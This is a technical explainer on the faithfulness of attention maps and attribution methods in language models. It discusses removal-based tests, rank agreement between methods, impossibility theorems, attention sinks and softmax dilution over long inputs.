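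This mistake is easy to make with grammatical gender, because French often marks it more than once. In *On dispose de son rapport ?*, the noun *rapport* is masculine, and *son* also shows this, since a feminine noun beginning with a consonant would take *sa*. A model that can infer *il* from either word will still produce it when *rapport* is removed. Its removal map would show low scores for both words, and a developer might conclude that the model had ignored the French context.

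Removing words in pairs would reveal the redundancy, but 50 tokens make 1,225 pairs. Shapley values require far more runs, since each order of $n$ tokens takes $n$ runs and there are $n!$ orders. In practice, people sample a few orders. Shapley values also depend on many partial inputs unlike anything in the training data. Random removals like those Cohen-Wang and colleagues used are a compromise that takes less computation. If each word is missing half the time, the first word has an effect of 1 when the second is missing and 0 otherwise, so its average effect is one half.

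### Why one word and not another

A classifier chooses among a few labels, but a language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens, and its choice has to satisfy many requirements at once. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, asked why GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Gradient times input gave most of the credit to "from". That is reasonable because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the verb was "barking".

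Contrastive attribution explains the difference between the chosen token $y_t$ and an alternative $y_f$, called the foil. With $q$ for the model's output score, gradient times input becomes

$$S_i^*=\nabla_{x_i}\big[q(y_t\mid x)-q(y_f\mid x)\big]\cdot x_i.$$

The word "dog" stands out when the foil is "crying", and "stop" stands out when the foil is "walking". The contrastive version of word removal measures how much deleting a word narrows the gap between the model's scores for the predicted token and the foil.

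For both methods, the contrastive score is the score for the chosen token minus the score for the foil, so evidence that favours both tokens equally cancels out. Suppose the comma after *Oui* raises the logits of *il* and *elle* by 2 each, while *rapport* raises *il* by 1 and lowers *elle* by 1. An ordinary map for *il* would be darkest on the comma, but a contrastive map with *elle* as the foil gives the comma 0 and *rapport* 2.

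Yin and Neubig also applied the method to an English-French translation model. For "I ordered a new vase and it arrived today", both kinds of map showed that the English word "vase" favoured *il*. The map for the choice of *il* over *elle* also highlighted the French words *nouveau vase*. Each of these words reveals the gender, so removing one word at a time could miss the evidence. This is a single hand-picked example, though, and no one altered the sentence to see whether the pronoun changed.

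A larger test used pairs of English sentences that differ in one word, the target, which makes one sentence grammatical and the other ungrammatical, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". Each map was scored on how high it ranked the word that determines the correct target, here "Katherine", by averaging 1 divided by that word's rank. For gender agreement in GPT-2, the score rose from 0.47 with ordinary gradient times input to 0.79 with the contrastive version, while random scores got 0.72. But when the deciding word came directly before the target, as in "that store", the ordinary version scored 0.98 and the contrastive one 0.60. The ordinary map tends to highlight the preceding token regardless of which word is decisive, so it does well when that token is the deciding word. Contrast helped more as the deciding word got further from the target, which is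 encouraging for pronouns. However, the test measures plausibility, because it compares maps with grammar.

Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient times input and 65.6% with the contrastive version. The improvement is small, even though the students knew which two words to compare. In other settings, a developer has to choose the foil (the word to compare against), and the choice can change the map.

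### Saliency and word alignment

Some of the early evidence for attribution over attention came from word alignment. Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained three kinds of translation model and had each process human translations with known alignments. For every target word, they compared the source words picked out by attention with those picked out by gradient times input. They also tried SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from several noisy copies of the embeddings, in this case 30. The table gives alignment error rates from German into English.

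| Model | Attention | Gradient times input | Gradient times input with SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 38.5% | 33.1% | 27.3% |
| Recurrent | 42.8% | 47.5% | 31.4% |
| Transformer | 53.4% | 77.7% | 36.4% |

Gradients beat attention in all three models with SmoothGrad, but without it they were worse than attention in two, and by a wide margin in the Transformer. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the Transformer being strongly non-linear, which makes the gradient at a single point a poor guide to what a larger change would do. Adding the same noise to attention made its error rate worse in all three models, so the noise alone doesn't explain the improvement. Ding and colleagues chose the amount of noise using 30 of the German-English test sentences, but the same setting also worked for French and Romanian.

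The comparison put attention at a disadvantage because Ding and colleagues averaged the attention weights in the Transformer's final layer over all heads. Kobayashi and colleagues later got much better alignments from raw attention weights by matching source words to the decoder's input token. The models differ, but some of the advantage of gradients in 2019 probably came from a poor method of reading alignments from attention.

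Ding and colleagues themselves advise against using alignment to benchmark attribution methods, because it is often ambiguous which words correspond. They suggest subject-verb agreement, where the right answer is clearer. Arras and colleagues later built such a test from real sentences. It uses attribution methods to explain the difference between the logits of two verb forms, and measures how much of the positive relevance falls on the verb's subject.

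## How faithfulness is tested, and why the tests disagree

Nobody knows how much each word matters to a large model, so researchers can't check a map's faithfulness directly. They rely on indirect tests, and a map that does well on one can do badly on another. Even the subject-verb test is indirect, because it scores a map against grammar, and a model can produce the right verb form without using the subject.

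### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two widely used scores come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each answer. Agreement with those marks measures only plausibility, so DeYoung and colleagues added two scores that need no human judgement. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted class for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the words that a map ranks highest. Then

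$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r).$$

Here $x\setminus r$ is the text without those words, and $m(r)$ is the probability when the model receives only those words. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) explains that a faithful selection should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

Suppose a model gives a 0.90 probability that the review "The acting is superb and the ending is wonderful" is positive, and three maps select different words.

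| Selected words | Probability without them | Probability with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb", "wonderful" | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| "superb" | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| "the ending" | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.38 |

"Superb" is nearly sufficient for the prediction, but its comprehensiveness score is almost as low as that of "the ending", because "wonderful" still supports the prediction when "superb" is removed. The two scores conflict, though neither is wrong. DeYoung and colleagues say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question, and they decline to favour any one metric.

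### Texts with words missing

Both scores face the same objection as the removal of single tokens, which is that the model may be reacting to an input unlike its training data. For example, a model trained on film reviews may be given only the word "superb", or a review with its adjectives cut out.

Comparing a map with a random selection of words partly controls for the oddness of text with words removed. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports such a comparison on ERASER's articles about clinical trials. Comprehensiveness was 0.05 for random words, 0.13 for attention and 0.15 for gradients. The higher scores suggest that the maps include some words that matter to the model's prediction, provided that removing random words leaves the text as odd as removing the words a map selects.

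The same paper then describes a procedure for gaming the scores. The procedure raised comprehensiveness to 0.61 for attention and 0.65 for random words, while the model's F1 stayed at 58.2. This works because a model that can detect when words have been removed from a text can change its answers on those texts without changing its answers on intact ones. Ordinary models are not built to do this, but their scores also depend on how they happen to respond to inputs they never receive in normal use.

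### Keeping the same number of words

A softer kind of removal, which Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024, uses all of a map's scores instead of a cut-off. It treats each score $s_i$, between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping token $i$, and sets the embeddings of the other tokens to zero. Let $D_{\text{keep}}$ be how far the distribution over the next token moves from its original when the model receives this thinned text, and $D_0$ how far it moves when every embedding is zero. Soft sufficiency is

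$$\frac{\max(0,\,D_0-D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0},$$

and here a higher value is better. Soft comprehensiveness reverses the probabilities, so that high-scoring tokens tend to disappear, and divides the resulting movement by $D_0$.

Huang and Chan point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (January 2026) that a map with higher scores overall keeps more words. The table shows the effect on soft sufficiency for film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B. Value zeroing is the whole-layer score from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, and Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's method, which combines gradients with attention.

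| Method | Expected words kept | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Last-layer attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Size of gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores came second, which can't be a sign of faithfulness. The ranking mostly shows how many words each map kept.

Huang and Chan's solution is to raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each map so that

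$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha}=\pi,$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens and $\pi$ is the same target for all methods. With two tokens scored 0.8 and 0.2, for instance, $\alpha=2$ gives 0.64 and 0.04, which lowers the average from 0.50 to 0.34 without changing the order. They repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

The new test nearly reversed the ranking. On the film reviews, attention and value zeroing took the top two places in both Llama and Mistral-7B, and random scores came last. The new ranking depends more on which words a map favours than on how many it keeps.

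The soft metrics still don't produce a single winner. Averaged over five datasets, no method clearly led on soft sufficiency, while Grad-ELLM led on soft comprehensiveness in both models. In one model it averaged 0.919, against 0.768 for attention and 0.779 for random scores. But this lead comes from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, where scores reached 2.4. Without BoolQ, attention averages 0.57, Grad-ELLM 0.55 and random scores 0.50. A value above 1 means that removing some of the words changed the output more than removing all of them, so the unnatural input probably still affects the results. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers in Grad-ELLM for each dataset and model based on its results on these same metrics. They acknowledge that zeroed embeddings may differ from natural text.

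The choice of test also changed how the methods ranked within a single model. When Huang and Chan deleted Mistral's input words from the highest score down and counted changed answers, attention did best, but the size of the gradient did best when they added words back in that order. In Llama-3.1-70B, last-layer attention had the best average for soft sufficiency and was a close second for soft comprehensiveness, so raw weights do not fail every test.

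In another version of the test, Huang and Chan froze the attention weights at their values for the intact text, so that removing a word changed only the content it carried. Several gradient methods then beat attention by small margins. Like LRP with constant weights, this version gives a word no credit for directing attention. The two versions therefore measure different kinds of dependence, and a ranking of methods from one may not hold for the other.

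Most attribution methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the model needs that much text to do the task or the maps rank the wrong words highest. These tests give little support for reading a heatmap by its few darkest words, as most people do.

### When the model already knows the answer

Removing text can fail as a test even when the shortened text reads naturally. For example, a user might supply documentation saying that a function exists in an old version of a software library, when the model has already learned this in training. Removing the documentation leaves the answer unchanged, so the documentation gets a low score even though it supports the answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, July 2026) studies this problem.

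They controlled what the models knew by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B and two Qwen3 models on a set of cybersecurity documents. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, they built a context from three passages in those documents and three in documents left out of the fine-tuning. They used four attribution methods to score the passages for each original model and its fine-tuned copy. ContextCite is the separate regression that Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared with AT2. AttriBoT approximates the effect of removing one passage at a time, TracLLM searches long contexts for influential passages, and TokenShapley combines Shapley-style values with retrieval.

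The rankings changed considerably after fine-tuning. Trinh and colleagues compared the rankings before and after with an overlap score that is 1 for identical rankings, with half of the weight on whether the top passage is the same. The averages were between 0.34 and 0.56, while two random orderings of six passages would score about a third. The methods also couldn't identify which passages the model already knew. When they used simple rules to turn the methods' scores into labels, the best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

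Trinh and colleagues regard the changed rankings as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. Whether it is a failure depends on what the score is for. If a faithful score reflects what the output depended on, a passage's score should fall when the fine-tuned model no longer needs it. But someone verifying the answer needs to know which passage supports it, and a removal score can't show that. The failure to label the passages is less open to dispute, though unsurprising, because a single low score can't distinguish an irrelevant passage from one whose content the model has already learned. The same problem arises with pronouns. If a translation model writes *il* by default, removing *rapport* changes little, and the map can't show whether the model had also identified the gender.

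The study also shows how a test can favour methods that resemble it. On three other datasets, Trinh and colleagues used the two measures from the AT2 experiments: how far the output's log-probability falls when the top passages are removed, and how well the scores predict the effects of random removals. ContextCite, which fits its scores to random removals, predicted their effects best for every model and dataset. When only the top passage was removed, AttriBoT's choice produced the largest fall in both Qwen models, but not in Llama.

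Trinh and colleagues' alternative uses correct answers instead of probabilities. It measures how much of the accuracy gained from the context remains with only the top passages, and how much is lost without them. These are accuracy-based versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. In Qwen3-32B, the three passages TracLLM ranked highest preserved the whole gain, but removing them lost only 44% of it. The other passages evidently contained much of the same information.

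### Comparing the methods with each other

Jain and Wallace avoided some of these problems by checking whether attention ranked words in the same order as other methods. Their comparison is convincing only if the other methods broadly agree with each other, as gradients and leave-one-out mostly did in their BiLSTMs. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) checked whether this agreement holds for newer methods and for a Transformer.

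They trained BiLSTMs and fine-tuned DistilBERT on five datasets, then explained 500 test examples from each dataset with attention and five attribution methods. They used raw attention weights for the BiLSTMs and attention rollout for DistilBERT. Three of the attribution methods were integrated gradients, LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs for altered copies of the text, and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input. The other two approximate Shapley values. Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT. The table gives the average Kendall's $\tau$ for film reviews (IMDB) and sentence pairs (SNLI).

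| Pair of methods | BiLSTM, IMDB | BiLSTM, SNLI | DistilBERT, IMDB | DistilBERT, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
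| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.39 |

On film reviews with the BiLSTM, attention is the outlier, as Jain and Wallace would expect. In DistilBERT, the other methods also disagree with one another. DeepLIFT agrees more with attention than with integrated gradients, and even the two approximations of Shapley values barely agree.

If there is one true order of importance, low agreement between two methods shows that at most one of their rankings matches it, but not which one, if either. The methods can also be right about different things. Gradients and removals, for example, measure the effects of changes of very different sizes. High agreement doesn't show that two methods are right, either. Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP agree best in the table because they share most of their calculation, so errors in that shared part would affect both.

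Part of the disagreement, as in Jain and Wallace's comparison, arises because $\tau$ gives weight to unimportant words. Neely and colleagues show a sentence for which almost all the heatmaps highlight "technically", yet the average $\tau$ is 0.01. Comparing only the top few words doesn't reliably solve this. Neely and colleagues cite later work by Krishna and colleagues that found widespread disagreement there too.

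Neely and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention, and this seems right. They suggest instead having people check whether explanations match human intuition for the task. That would measure plausibility, so it can't replace a test of faithfulness.

### What complete and linear methods cannot reveal

Some limits are mathematical and apply whatever test researchers use. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues consider methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness is the property already described for integrated gradients, except that the baseline output can be an average over several inputs. They call a method linear if, whenever the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated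 gradients and SHAP, the standard approximation of Shapley values, have both properties.

The theorem concerns someone who sees the scores for one input and must infer how the output responds when one feature changes slightly from its current value, for example whether it rises or falls. A person who ignores the scores and answers "falls" with probability $p$ is right with probability $p$ when the output falls and $1-p$ when it rises, so these two probabilities add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based on complete and linear scores can guarantee a higher total across all models in a moderately rich class. The class must contain enough piecewise linear functions, a condition that neural networks of reasonable size meet.

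Functions of a single input show the reason. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, completeness requires all three functions below to have the same score.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Integrated gradients | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x/2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $\min(x,1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $\min(2x,\,3-x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The score can therefore be 1 whether the output rises, stays flat or falls when the input increases slightly, whereas the plain gradient differs between the three cases.

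The theorem rules out a guarantee, but the methods may still work on a particular trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the methods can also fail on average, both for polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets of tables and images. The scores are reliable for linear models, and gradients are reliable for extremely small changes. To find the effect of a larger change, one can make the change and run the model, many times if necessary. The theorem doesn't cover raw gradients or attention weights, because neither is complete, but this is no evidence that they work better for large changes.

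The theorem applies less directly to deleted words, because it concerns changes that stop short of the baseline, whereas deletion replaces a word with the baseline itself. Integrated gradients can also fail in that case. In the earlier example of a maximum of two inputs, it gave the stronger input a score far larger than the effect of removing that input.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that Bilodeau and colleagues' result is unsurprising for complex models, and gives an impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual ones. In the subtitle example, *son* and *rapport* would be a natural group because both reveal the same gender.

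### Agreement and validity

In August 2026, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, proposed a definition of faithfulness that covers both inaccurate scores and unnatural inputs. It has two conditions, which apply to a stated set of interventions, such as masking a token. The first is agreement. If $\hat\Delta$ is the change in the output that the scores predict and $\Delta$ is the change that occurs, then

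$$|\Delta-\hat\Delta|\le\xi$$

for a chosen tolerance $\xi$. The second is validity, which requires that training prepared the model for the altered inputs.

Under this definition, most removal experiments on ordinary language models provide little evidence for or against faithfulness. A score might perfectly predict the effect of deleting a word and still fail on validity, because next-token training doesn't normally include texts with words removed. Faithfulness also depends on the intervention, so a map could be faithful for masking single words but not for masking pairs.

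Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which built its model, Steerling-8B, to meet such conditions. In training, the model fills in random tokens hidden behind a mask symbol, so it learns to treat the mask as a missing word. They explain an output using integrated gradients, with the mask as the baseline.

This makes full masking a valid intervention, but it doesn't establish agreement. Madsen and colleagues define input attribution as the change in the output when the mask replaces a token, but they calculate a different quantity, and the example of the maximum shows how much the two can differ. Their four interpretability metrics concern the model's internal concepts, and none measures whether the input scores predict the effects of masking. The model was trained only on the two ends of the path from mask to token, not on the blended embeddings in between, although Madsen and colleagues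 describe the path as one it was trained on.

### Which tests can decide between the four views

Rank correlation with gradient or removal scores can't show whether attribution should replace attention, because using it as a test assumes that attribution is right. This weakens part of Jain and Wallace's case and, equally, Abnar and Zuidema's evidence for rollout, which consisted of such correlations. Agreement with human translators measures how sensible a map looks rather than its faithfulness to the model.

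Removal tests are more useful for comparing raw weights, corrected weights and gradients, since none of these is calculated from removals. The comparison is fair only if the same amount of text is removed for every method and a random ranking is included as a baseline. It is less fair when one of the methods was trained on removals, as AT2 was. Freezing the attention weights builds in the assumption that a word matters only through the content it carries, which suits corrections based on value vectors. Changing a head directly can show that an output depends on that head, but not that the darkest cell in its map marks the right word.

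Replacing words with other natural words avoids several of these assumptions. In the subtitle example, one could change "report" to "letter" and *son rapport* to *sa lettre*, then check whether the more probable pronoun changes from *il* to *elle*. Both versions are ordinary text, so the test comes close to meeting the validity condition without special training, and its outcome doesn't depend on any attribution method. A map passes if it predicts which replacements will change the pronoun. The test can't show how much *sa* and *lettre* each contributed, and someone has to write the pairs, but it directly examines the pronoun choice that the map is supposed to explain.

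## What longer inputs do to attention weights

Most experiments on attention maps have used sentences, reviews or short passages, but document translation systems and large language models receive thousands of tokens at once. Inputs this long can cause three problems. The weights can lose their connection to the output, so that moving weight to other tokens wouldn't change it. The model's attention can become diffuse, in which case a map with no strong peaks is accurate. Or the map can become too large to compute or read, even if every number in it is right. People may call any of these problems degradation, but they need different remedies. Correcting the map can help with the first, whereas diffuse attention calls for a change to the model.

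### Different weights, exactly the same output

Jain and Wallace searched for and found alternative attention weights that left a model's prediction almost unchanged. Brunner and colleagues proved that when a Transformer's input is long enough, alternative weights exist that leave an attention head's output exactly unchanged.

Let the row vector $a$ hold the $n$ weights from one position, and let row $j$ of the matrix $T$ be the vector that weight $a_j$ multiplies. The head's output is then $aT$. Each row of $T$ comes from a value vector with only $d$ entries, so $T$ has rank at most $d$, however many tokens there are. Adding a change $\tilde a$ to the weights leaves the output the same if

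$$\tilde aT=0,\qquad \sum_j\tilde a_j=0.$$

The second condition keeps the sum of the weights at 1. Together, the two conditions give at most $d+1$ independent equations in $n$ unknowns, which leaves at least $n-d-1$ free dimensions. The new weights must also be nonnegative, but softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough step in any free direction is allowed. Everything after the head then receives the same vector as before, so the model's prediction is identical.

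Suppose the head dimension is 1 and three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give an output of $0.6\times1+0.2\times2=1$. The weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) give the same output, even though they put no weight on the middle token, which had the most weight in the first map. Here $n-d-1=1$, so the weights can move along only one direction, $(1,-2,1)$, without changing the output or their sum. Starting from (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), one can add up to 0.3 times this vector or subtract up to 0.2 times it before a weight reaches zero.

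With BERT's head dimension of 64, the result guarantees at least one free direction for inputs of 66 tokens or more, and at least 447 at 512 tokens. In a decoder, $n$ counts only the tokens that the position can attend to. The subtitle exchange about the report is far shorter than 66 tokens, so its weights are probably unique. They may still be unfaithful, since a large weight on a vector with a very small norm is misleading at any input length.

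The alternative weights can also be close to the original ones. If one token has nearly all the weight, the other weights are already near zero, so they can rise but hardly fall. Moving much weight off that token then leaves the output unchanged only if its vector is close to a weighted average of the other tokens' vectors. This objection therefore applies less to sharply focused rows than the number of dimensions alone suggests.

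### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues' remedy is to split the weights into a part that $T$ maps to zero and a part at right angles to it. They call the second part effective attention:

$$a^{\perp}=a-\text{proj}_{\{\tilde a\,:\,\tilde aT=0\}}\,a.$$

In the example, this amounts to projecting the weights onto the vector of values, (0, 1, 2). The result is (0, 0.2, 0.4), which also gives an output of 1. The first token's entry is 0 because its value is 0. The entries no longer sum to 1, and in other cases some can be negative.

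"On Identifiability in Transformers" compares raw attention in BERT with effective attention, which leaves out the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output, on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. Below 64 tokens, the two were identical. Above that, their correlation fell as the passages got longer. In the middle layers, raw attention peaked on the separator token, but this peak disappeared from effective attention, so the weight there had no effect on the output.

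In one passage about the children of military families, raw attention in one layer-4 head went mostly to special tokens and nearby words. With the ineffective part removed, the largest weight away from the diagonal connected the verb "make", whose object is "them", to another "them" 48 positions away. Brunner and colleagues regard the two pronouns as coreferential, but they warn against drawing much from a single example.

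In the small example, the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) have the same effective attention, as does every other set of weights with the same output. Effective attention depends only on the output and the value vectors, so it can't show which of these sets of weights the model used. At most $d$ independent numbers determine a whole row of effective attention, however long the input is.

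Effective attention can also disagree with the other corrections. Multiplying each raw weight by the size of its value, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, gives 0.6 for the second token and 0.4 for the third, whereas effective attention ranks the third token higher. Both methods discard weight that has no effect, but they divide the rest differently among the tokens, and there is no algebraic reason to prefer either.

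### Which alternatives could a head produce?

The proof treats the weights as free variables, but a head has to compute them from queries and keys. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that this restricts the possible weights. The score matrix $QK^T$ has rank at most $d_k$, the number of entries in a key, so any alternative map must also come from a score matrix of rank at most $d_k$. Taking logarithms of the alternative weights recovers those scores up to a constant for each row, so one can check the rank.

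Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a small sentiment classifier with keys of size 64 and gave it film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they constructed 1,000 alternative maps that satisfied all of Brunner and colleagues' conditions. Each map would have needed a score matrix of full rank, more than 64, which the head couldn't have produced. This resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to Jain and Wallace, that an alternative counts only if a model could arrive at it.

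The experiment doesn't rule out attainable alternatives. Bhardwaj and colleagues drew their alternatives at random, and random matrices almost always have full rank, so the sample would have missed the special cases that matter. They accept that the weights may still not be unique. Their reply also doesn't undermine the case for effective attention, because the part of the actual weights that $T$ maps to zero contributes nothing to the output, whether or not the head could have produced a different map. A reader who takes a dark cell as a sign of influence can therefore be wrong even when the map is the only attainable one.

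Bhardwaj and colleagues also proposed making the value vectors as long as the token embeddings, 512 entries instead of 64, and adding the heads' outputs instead of joining them end to end. On film reviews, this kept the weights unique up to about 380 tokens. The limit was below 512 because vectors for related words are partly redundant. Accuracy did not fall across ten classification tasks, but the models tested were one-layer encoders. Value vectors also can't be made long enough to match an input of 100,000 tokens.

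### Attention sinks

Current language models have a counterpart to BERT's separator peak, usually at the first token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines such tokens, called attention sinks, as ones that receive a lot of attention but contribute little. It reports that the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, reports that the first token receives 20 to 50% of all attention in some cases. *Contribution Weights* found an even larger average share in LLaMA-3.1-8B.

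The usual explanation for attention sinks is that softmax weights must sum to 1. When no token is relevant to a head, its weight still has to go somewhere, and the first token is always available. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks are useful because they keep the model from mixing the tokens' vectors too much, and that context length and depth affect how sinks behave. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) disputes that the softmax is the cause. It traces sinks to one layer that greatly enlarges the first token's vector and makes it nearly the same for every input. Sinks appear in the layers that follow. These accounts may be compatible, since a network that needs to discard attention could do so through this layer.

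A sink distorts a heatmap most obviously through the colour scale. If the first token has a weight of 0.70 and "report" has 0.06, the cell for "report" looks almost blank, although it gets a fifth of the weight that isn't on the sink. To correct this, people often delete the sink's column and rescale the row, which gives "report" 0.20. But a head with 0.98 on the sink and 0.004 on "report" also gives 0.20 after rescaling. "Report" then looks equally important in both rows, even though the first head gives it 15 times as much weight.

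Averaging over heads makes attention maps even harder to interpret because sinks differ in strength. *Surgery* (2026) shows a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 of Llama3-8B-Instruct and a weak one in the first head of layer 1. An average mixes heads that attend mainly to the text with heads that put most of their weight on the sink and add little to the output. Attention rollout has a similar problem because it multiplies raw weights across layers, including the weight on the sink.

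The sink still matters to the model. In the row with 0.70 on the first token, the other tokens share 0.30. If the first token were missing and the scores stayed the same, every other weight would be more than three times as large. The sink thus controls how much the head adds, even if its own vector is close to zero. It may also carry content. *BOS Summary* (2026), which concerns models that process images and text, cites recent work arguing that the sink holds global information that shapes the output. Correcting for vector length or direction is therefore safer than deleting the column, because a correction keeps whatever the sink contributes.

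### Dilution

Diluted attention weights can accurately show that a model's attention has spread out, whereas non-identifiability and sinks make the weights a misleading guide to what affects the output.

If one token's score exceeds all the others by $\Delta$ and the others are equal, its weight among $n$ tokens is

$$\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+n-1}.$$

If one token's score is 5 higher than the others', which are all equal, it gets 0.60 of the attention weight among 100 tokens, 0.13 among 1,000 and 0.015 among 10,000. Its score stays the same, but in the longest input the small weights of the other 9,999 tokens add up to almost all of the total. To keep a weight of 0.60 among 10,000 tokens, its score would have to be about 9.6 higher than the others'.

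Dilution doesn't change the order of the weights, so it matters less to someone who only wants to know which cell is darkest. But it makes the size of a weight hard to interpret. A weight of 0.015 among 10,000 tokens is 146 times what the token would get if all the weights were equal, even though it seems negligible. The 0.60 among 100 tokens is only 60 times the equal share. By that comparison, the token stands out more in the long input, although it contributes much less to the sum.

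Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that no softmax head can avoid this forever. If the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores is at most $\delta$, then every weight satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta}\le a_j\le\frac{1}{n}e^{\delta}.$$

A Transformer has a finite vocabulary and its layers are continuous functions, so its attention scores stay within fixed limits however long the input is. Every attention weight must therefore approach zero as the input length $n$ grows.

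How soon this happens depends on $\delta$. Veličković and colleagues gave two Gemma models about 4,000 tokens of code and found average gaps of 5.69 and 5.82. At that length, the bound limits each weight in a head with a gap of 5.8 to at most about 0.08. But the widest gap in the smaller model was 14.78, and for that head the bound doesn't limit the weights until the input reaches millions of tokens. The theorem shows that heads must eventually become diffuse, but not that the particular heads a task relies on have already done so.

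They also trained a network with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set. Training used sets of up to 16 items. Accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, and the attention map became diffuse over the same range. Since all the information had to pass through that one head, the diffuse map probably showed the cause of the errors.

### Dilution in a model that searches documents

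A token with a diluted weight can still dominate a head's output if the other tokens' vectors point in random directions and largely cancel. For example, 9,999 such vectors of equal length, each with a weight of about 0.0001, would have a weighted sum only about 0.01 times as long as one vector. A relevant token with a weight of 0.015 and a vector of the same length would contribute more than that sum. Checking whether this happens requires measuring the vectors as well as the weights.

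In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters to read a collection of documents and a query, then output the four-digit code of the document that answers the query. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on up to 10,000, or about a million tokens. At the position just before the code, they split one layer's attention output into the part from the relevant document and the part from everything else. The table gives the results for MS MARCO, a set of web search queries. The last column is for a conventional retriever, built on the same base model, that represents each document as a separate vector and compares it with the query.

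| Documents | Relevant document's share of the attention output | Length of the whole output | Correct answers | Correct answers, conventional retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 47.5 | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 45.4 | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 43.0 | 43.8% | 52.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 36.9 | 18.8% | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 30.3 | 0.2% | 20.2% |

The whole output shrank by only 36% because the other documents did not cancel out, but the relevant document's share of it almost vanished. The later layers therefore received a vector of similar size made almost entirely from the other documents. In this case, a map with almost no weight on the relevant document would be correct.

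Dilution explains only part of the fall in accuracy. The conventional retriever, which has no softmax over documents, also dropped, from 95.5% to 20.2%, because a larger collection contains more near matches. Up to 1,000 documents, the two systems did about equally well, even though the relevant document's share of the weight had already fallen to 0.74. The gap between them at larger sizes is therefore a better estimate of the harm from dilution than the total fall in accuracy. The relevant document's weight declined partly because its own scores fell as the collection grew, and not only because there were more competing documents.

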